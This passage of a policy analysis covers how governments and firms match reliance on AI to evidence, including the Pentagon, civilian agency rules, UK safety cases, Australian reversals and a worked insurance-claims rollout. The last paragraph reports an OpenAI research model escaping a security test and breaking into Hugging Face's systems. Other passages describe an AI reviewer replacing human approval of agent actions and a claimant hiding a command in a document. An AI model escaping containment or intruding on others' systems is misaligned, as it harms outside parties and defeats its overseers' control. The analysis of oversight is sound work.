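The government has a serious argument that elected officials and the courts should decide which military operations are allowed, and that a commander should not discover in the middle of one that a supplier has switched off the software. The companies also have a reasonable interest in not supplying tools for purposes they object to, and they can refuse the business.

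The dispute is mostly about ethics and authority, but it also affects reliability. A model can perform badly at a task even when the use is lawful. Makers of aircraft parts state the conditions in which a part is safe, and nobody regards that as interfering with the chain of command. If "any lawful use" discourages suppliers from giving similar warnings about a model, or officials from heeding them, the Pentagon will lose some of the best evidence about how the model fails.

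### Civilian agencies

Civilian use of AI has also grown quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 571 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for these agencies and issued the main ones in April 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Trump's June memorandum treats them as the model for rules on national security systems.

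The strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Software that helps decide whether someone receives disability benefits would normally qualify, while a program that summarizes meetings would not. A use can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions like those it will face and assess its likely effects. Somebody at the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who run it and give those affected a way to appeal. If a supplier will not share its code or data, the agency can test the system by sending it questions and checking the answers. The agency must stop any high-impact use that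 does not meet these requirements.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot projects are largely exempt, which lets agencies gather evidence with less effort. The same agency chooses the system, tests it and grants the waiver, which is the weak point of the process.

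A companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier, to keep suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission, and to write contracts that let agencies keep checking performance. Without such terms, an agency may be responsible for a system it has no practical way to examine.

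The budget office also wants agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, through an online repository run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. GAO examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration itself, were not prepared to contribute because their policies did not require them to collect such lessons, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

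That leaves each agency to discover the same problems for itself. If one hospital system learns that a supplier's contract prevents independent testing, the next buyer should hear about it before signing. Collecting these lessons takes far less staff time than repeating a bad purchase.

### Britain asks for a safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in November 2024. It covers all AI in the ministry, from office software to weapons, and applies from a system's planning to its retirement. Each major defense organization must name a senior officer responsible for applying the rules. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in AI-enabled weapons, which is about as vague as the American wording.

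An older British practice is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The people who want to use the system have to make that argument and revise it if the use or setting changes. This suits AI models, which can be ready for one job but not another.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and they left many hazards without a proper analysis. An AI team could easily make the same mistake about a model that has worked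 well for a year.

Britain now has a Defence Safety Authority that investigates serious accidents. It is part of the ministry but outside the chain of command, which gives it some independence from the people who approved the systems involved. However, it learns mostly from accidents, and an AI system that gives bad advice may do a great deal of harm without causing anything that looks like an accident.

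### The White House accord

These rules all apply to governments as users of AI. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

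The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They could gain useful experience that way, and the auditors may help write better standards. But the first audits will have no common benchmark unless the auditors wait for one. Each company also selects and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the law limits it by making them answer to regulators and investors as well.

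An earlier order, signed on June 2, asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release. MeriTalk reports that this too is voluntary, and that the government would get a model up to 30 days before the company's other trusted partners. A company that declines can still release the model, though it may displease the government, which is an important customer.

An agency can't learn from either arrangement whether a model is good enough for its own work. Even if an auditor confirms that a company guards its models against theft and investigates incidents promptly, the model might still misread a veteran's medical file. The audits could save agencies from each investigating the supplier, leaving them more time to test the model on their own cases.

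### Is slow adoption itself dangerous?

Hegseth and Trump argue that officials tend to ignore the harm caution does. In his June memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept good technology from the troops while rival countries went ahead. CSIS similarly argues that Russia gains experience from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot catch up by deliberating. It recommends that American forces begin experimenting in their own exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

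The paper is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The argument for experimenting in exercises holds either way, because exercises produce the evidence that anyone ordering a system into combat assumes already exists.

An example shows when speed helps. Suppose an agency uses a model 10,000 times a month, and it fails 2% of the time. A new version will probably fail only 1% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that it is worse at the agency's job and fails 10% of the time. The supplier will replace it after four months.

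| What the agency does | Average failures over four months | Failures in the first month if the new version is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old version | 800 | 200 |
| Installs the new one and never checks it | 760 | 1,000 |
| Tests for a month, then installs it if it is better | 530 | 200 |
| Installs it, monitors it, and goes back after a month if it is worse | 520 | 1,000 |

Refusing the update has the worst average, so Hegseth is right that old models carry a risk of their own. But installing the new version blindly is only slightly better. Most of the benefit comes from finding out whether the new version works, and it hardly matters to the average whether the agency does that before or after installing it. (The example assumes that a month of testing or monitoring reliably gives the right answer.)

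Testing a system before installing it matters much more when a failure can kill someone. Monitoring after installation leads to about the same number of failures on average as testing first, but in the bad case it allows 1,000 failures in the first month instead of 200. An agency can reasonably install first if the system drafts routine letters, but it should test first if the system identifies aircraft. The three respondents who told GAO they did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems could not count on monitoring to limit failures.

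### Certification before contract award

Some reformers want the government to check an AI product before signing a contract, when it is still easy to refuse. In 2024 Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying it and put safeguards in the contract. Congress did not pass the bill.

Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been phasing in a cybersecurity rule that requires contractors who handle sensitive information to show they protect it well enough before they can win certain contracts. For more sensitive work, an outside assessor has to confirm it. In its fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers too. Meeting these rules helps protect against theft and tampering but doesn't show that a model gives good answers.

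Certifying performance is harder because a certificate, like a readiness level, would hold only for a particular job and version of the model. It would have to lapse when the supplier changed the model or the safeguards around it. The process could also shut out small companies that can't afford it. Agencies could still buy short trials of uncertified models, since those trials would provide much of the evidence for certification.

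Congress could add requirements of this kind to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act. Unlike the Pentagon's existing guidance, a legal requirement could not be waived by Hegseth's monthly board.

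## How can a firm match its reliance on AI to the evidence?

Private firms mostly decide for themselves whether an AI system is good enough to use. In Australia in 2025, a bank and a consulting firm both decided too early and had to reverse course in public.

### Two reversals in Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was answering some of its calls. According to ITPro, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union called that a lie. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* quotes the union's statement that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

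On August 21 the bank reversed the cuts. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", the Cootamundra Herald reported. The bank also conceded that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review.

The bank's claim and the union's could both be true. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while the number of people phoning the bank rose by more than that. But staffing depends on how many calls are left for people to answer, and the employees answering them could see the problem. TechRadar's conclusion that the bot could not do the work goes further than the bank's admission, which was about how many people it needed, not how well the bot answered.

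In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review whether a system for enforcing conditions on welfare payments worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The final report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included a fabricated quote from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found the errors and alerted the media.

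The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyze computer code, but Deloitte also used it to complete citations and summarize a court case. It later said this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter of apology, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations still held. They may hold, but a report is of little use to a client paying for assurance if the client has to check it.

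Deloitte could have found the errors cheaply. Looking up 200 references at five minutes each would take about two working days.

### A more gradual approach

OpenAI increased its reliance on AI gradually, and this seems to have worked, though the evidence is OpenAI's own. Its coding agents used to stop and ask a person before taking certain risky steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second AI agent took over most of those approvals. OpenAI tested the reviewer on dangerous actions, let employees use it, and released it to customers in April 2026. Sessions now stop for a person about 200 times less often, which is a measure of time saved. On safety, Trębacz and colleagues claim only that the reviewer still catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped.

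### How many firms see a profit?

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their employer's operating profit, about the same share as a year before.

About 6% of respondents were what McKinsey calls "high performers", people who credit AI with at least 5% of their employer's operating profit and describe its effect as significant. They were twice as likely as other respondents to say their firm had a defined process for measuring what AI achieves.

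The survey can't show that measurement makes AI profitable, because firms that already profit from AI may have more reason to measure it. The definition of a high performer also favors firms that measure, since respondents whose employers have never measured AI's effect can hardly attribute 5% of profit to it. In addition, the survey had only 92 high performers. The 37% figure is similarly uncertain, because the remaining respondents may include some whose firms gained from AI without knowing it and others whose firms lost money.

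The survey is more useful on job cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. A firm that laid people off based on that expectation would often have done so too soon.

### Choosing a task and a threshold

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 small claims a month: 6,000 for broken windshields, 3,000 for lost or damaged luggage and 1,000 for minor water damage at home. It wants an AI model to read each claim and either pay it, up to $1,000, or pass it to a person. The model may not refuse claims or handle any that involve injuries or suspected fraud. These limits cap the cost of any one mistake and leave every refusal to a person.

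An employee costs $20 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong. The model costs $2. The insurer estimates that a wrong payment costs it $400 on average, including complaints and lost customers. A claim handled by an employee therefore costs $28, of which $8 is the average cost of mistakes. If the model gets a fraction *p* of claims wrong, it is cheaper when

$$2 + 400p < 28$$

which means an error rate below 6.5%. This is the break-even rule again, with the insurer's own staff as the alternative.

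But the $400 is a guess. If a mistake costs three times that, or $1,200, the break-even rate falls to 3.5%. The insurer sets its limit at 3%, so the model would still be worth using.

### Running the model in shadow

For the first month, employees handle every claim as usual. The model also decides each claim, but the insurer only records its decisions, a practice called shadow running.

Employees make mistakes, and the model will sometimes make the same ones, so comparing their decisions will not catch every error. Experienced examiners therefore also review 600 claims of each type, without knowing which decisions were the model's and which were the employees'. They sample each type separately because 600 claims drawn at random from the whole month would include only about 60 involving water damage.

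The insurer will use the model on a type of claim only if it gets at most 10 of the 600 wrong. If the true error rate were 3%, so few mistakes would turn up less than 5% of the time. (A perfect record on 600 claims would support a limit of 0.5%, but the insurer doesn't need one that strict.)

| Type of claim | Claims a month | Wrong out of 600 | Error rate | Cost per claim with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
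| Windshield | 6,000 | 6 | 1.0% | $6 |
| Luggage | 3,000 | 9 | 1.5% | $8 |
| Water damage | 1,000 | 54 | 9.0% | $38 |

Across all 10,000 claims, the model's error rate is about 1.95%, slightly lower than the employees' 2%. An insurer that looked only at this average would give the model every claim and lose $10 on each water damage claim. If it leaves water damage claims to employees and gives the model the other two types, it saves $192,000 a month.

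### Releasing a small share

The insurer next lets the model pay a random 5% of windshield and luggage claims, or 450 a month, and examiners check all of them. If the model does as well as it did in shadow mode, it will make about five mistakes a month, costing roughly $2,000.

But live use may differ from the shadow run. Suppose the connection to the payment system drops a page from some files, and the error rate rises to 10%. The insurer then makes 45 wrong payments, costing $18,000. If it had released the model on all 9,000 claims at once, it would have made 900 wrong payments, costing $360,000.

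If the results hold up, the insurer raises the model's share to 25% and then to 90%. It leaves the last 10% with employees permanently. This gives up about $19,000 a month in savings, but it keeps employees in practice and lets the insurer compare them with the model on the same kinds of claims. The Commonwealth Bank could have made a similar comparison by sending a random half of its callers straight to a person.

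After that, examiners check 300 of the model's payments every month, for about $6,000. They should normally find three or four mistakes. Nine or more would trigger an investigation, which would happen by chance in only about one month in 100. If the error rate rose to 5%, that month's check would trigger an investigation about 96% of the time. If it rose to only 3%, the check would do so about half the time.

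These checks may miss fraud. Some claimants will work out that no person looks at claims under $1,000, and each of their claims may look fine on its own. The insurer should also watch for a growing number of claims just below the limit.

When the vendor updates the model, the insurer runs the new version on the 1,800 claims its examiners have already reviewed. This costs $3,600, and the examiners only need to look at claims where the decision has changed. Checking 90 such claims would take about 30 hours. The new version then starts again at 5%. New claims gradually become less like the old ones, so the insurer adds each month's checked claims to the set.

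### What to put in the contract

The insurer can do little of this without the vendor's cooperation, and its bargaining position is strongest before it signs. It should ask for:

- permission to test any version before using it, and to share the results with regulators and other customers
- 30 days' notice of changes to the model or its safeguards, with the option to stay on the old version for 90 days (urgent security fixes need an exception)
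- prompt reports of serious failures at other customers, and full records of what the model did with the insurer's own claims

The Deloitte case suggests two more contract terms. The first makes the last payment depend on a report that meets professional quality standards. DEWR had such a term, which gave it grounds to demand back A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. The second requires suppliers to disclose every use of AI. DEWR complained that Deloitte had never told it AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had explained this in a letter to another department.

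Even with a good contract, the insurer needs people who can handle claims without the model. If it switches the model off, 8,100 claims a month go back to employees. At half an hour per claim, that would take about 27 people. Keeping 27 people idle in case this happens would be wasteful, so the insurer could move some former claims staff to other jobs and call them back when needed, arrange help from an outside claims company, and let the least urgent claims wait. It should practice this by working without the model for a day every few months.

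Someone also needs the authority to stop the model without asking the executive who bought it. That person should probably be the manager responsible for the claims. The Jaguar team had similar authority, since it could refuse a finished technology from Ford's researchers.

### Developers who use their own models

AI developers are often the first to rely on a new model. By June 2026, 98% of OpenAI's employees used its coding agents, according to company figures (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*).

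OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Before employees use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its behavior, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. Employees' experience with the model then informs the decision to release it. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release, and OpenAI may hold a model back if the evidence falls short.

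This is a sensible order, but OpenAI's employees are poor stand-ins for its customers. They know the technology well and will notice faults that a claims clerk would miss. They also have little reason to trick the model into paying a false windshield claim.

OpenAI also judges its own product. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* let company leaders reject the advice of the internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. The committee seems to use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

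Outside scrutiny has been harder to arrange. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. OpenAI is open about some of the limits of its methods. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration the company is working toward.

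In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that customers should not depend on such reviews and that a provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility". He wants firms to treat a model like an employee with access to important systems who, without being malicious, may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Firms already limit what such employees can access and record what they do. Nadella also argues that no model should be the only check on its own work, that firms should keep testing the whole system as it changes, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

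For the insurer, this means putting the $1,000 limit in the payment system instead of the model's instructions. The model then cannot exceed it, even if a claimant hides a command in an uploaded document.

Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, since Microsoft sells software for controlling access and keeping such records, but the advice is good. The comparison with employees has one important weakness, which is that every copy of an updated model may start making the same new mistake at once, while employees rarely do. Controls designed for people may therefore react too slowly.

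### When checking costs more than the mistakes

For a lot of office work, extensive precautions with AI cost more than most errors would. If a good AI draft of a routine letter saves $4 of an employee's time and a bad one wastes $2, the tool is worth using even if nearly two-thirds of its drafts are bad. The employee reads every letter before sending it and will soon notice if the tool isn't helping, so a formal trial would waste money. The same goes for brainstorming, searching internal documents and writing code that automatic tests can check.

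The objection also applies in part to insurance claims. The shadow run costs $56,000, with $20,000 going to the model and $36,000 to the examiners. The delay costs more, because the insurer gives up $192,000 in savings while it waits, so it should keep the shadow run as short as it can. One week brings in about 1,500 windshield claims and 750 luggage claims, which is enough to test both types, so only water damage claims need a full month's shadow run. That cuts the cost of the delay to about $48,000. Running the model on last year's claims first would cause no delay, provided the insurer removes the original decisions from the files.

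Skipping the tests would be risky. If the model got 15% of windshield and luggage claims wrong, it would cost the insurer $306,000 a month more than its employees did, until somebody noticed the errors.

The full procedure isn't worthwhile for a small insurer with 200 claims a month. The model would save less than $4,000 a month, so the examiners' work alone would cost more than nine months of savings. The insurer would also need ten months to collect 600 luggage claims. It could instead rely on a larger insurer's test results, if the vendor's contract allows sharing, and check a few dozen of its own claims for obvious problems. Or its employees could review each of the model's decisions before it takes effect, although automation bias means they will probably approve some bad ones.

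The objection is weakest when other people suffer from the firm's mistakes. The insurer's $400 accounts for the customers it loses, but not for the trouble a wrong payment causes a family that needed the money. A firm that counts only its own losses will set its limit too high.

Developers face a larger version of this problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new controls add 20% computing overhead during development. That much overhead would be absurd for checking routine letters, but a failure during AI development can harm outsiders. In July, one of OpenAI's research models escaped a security test and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran the test.
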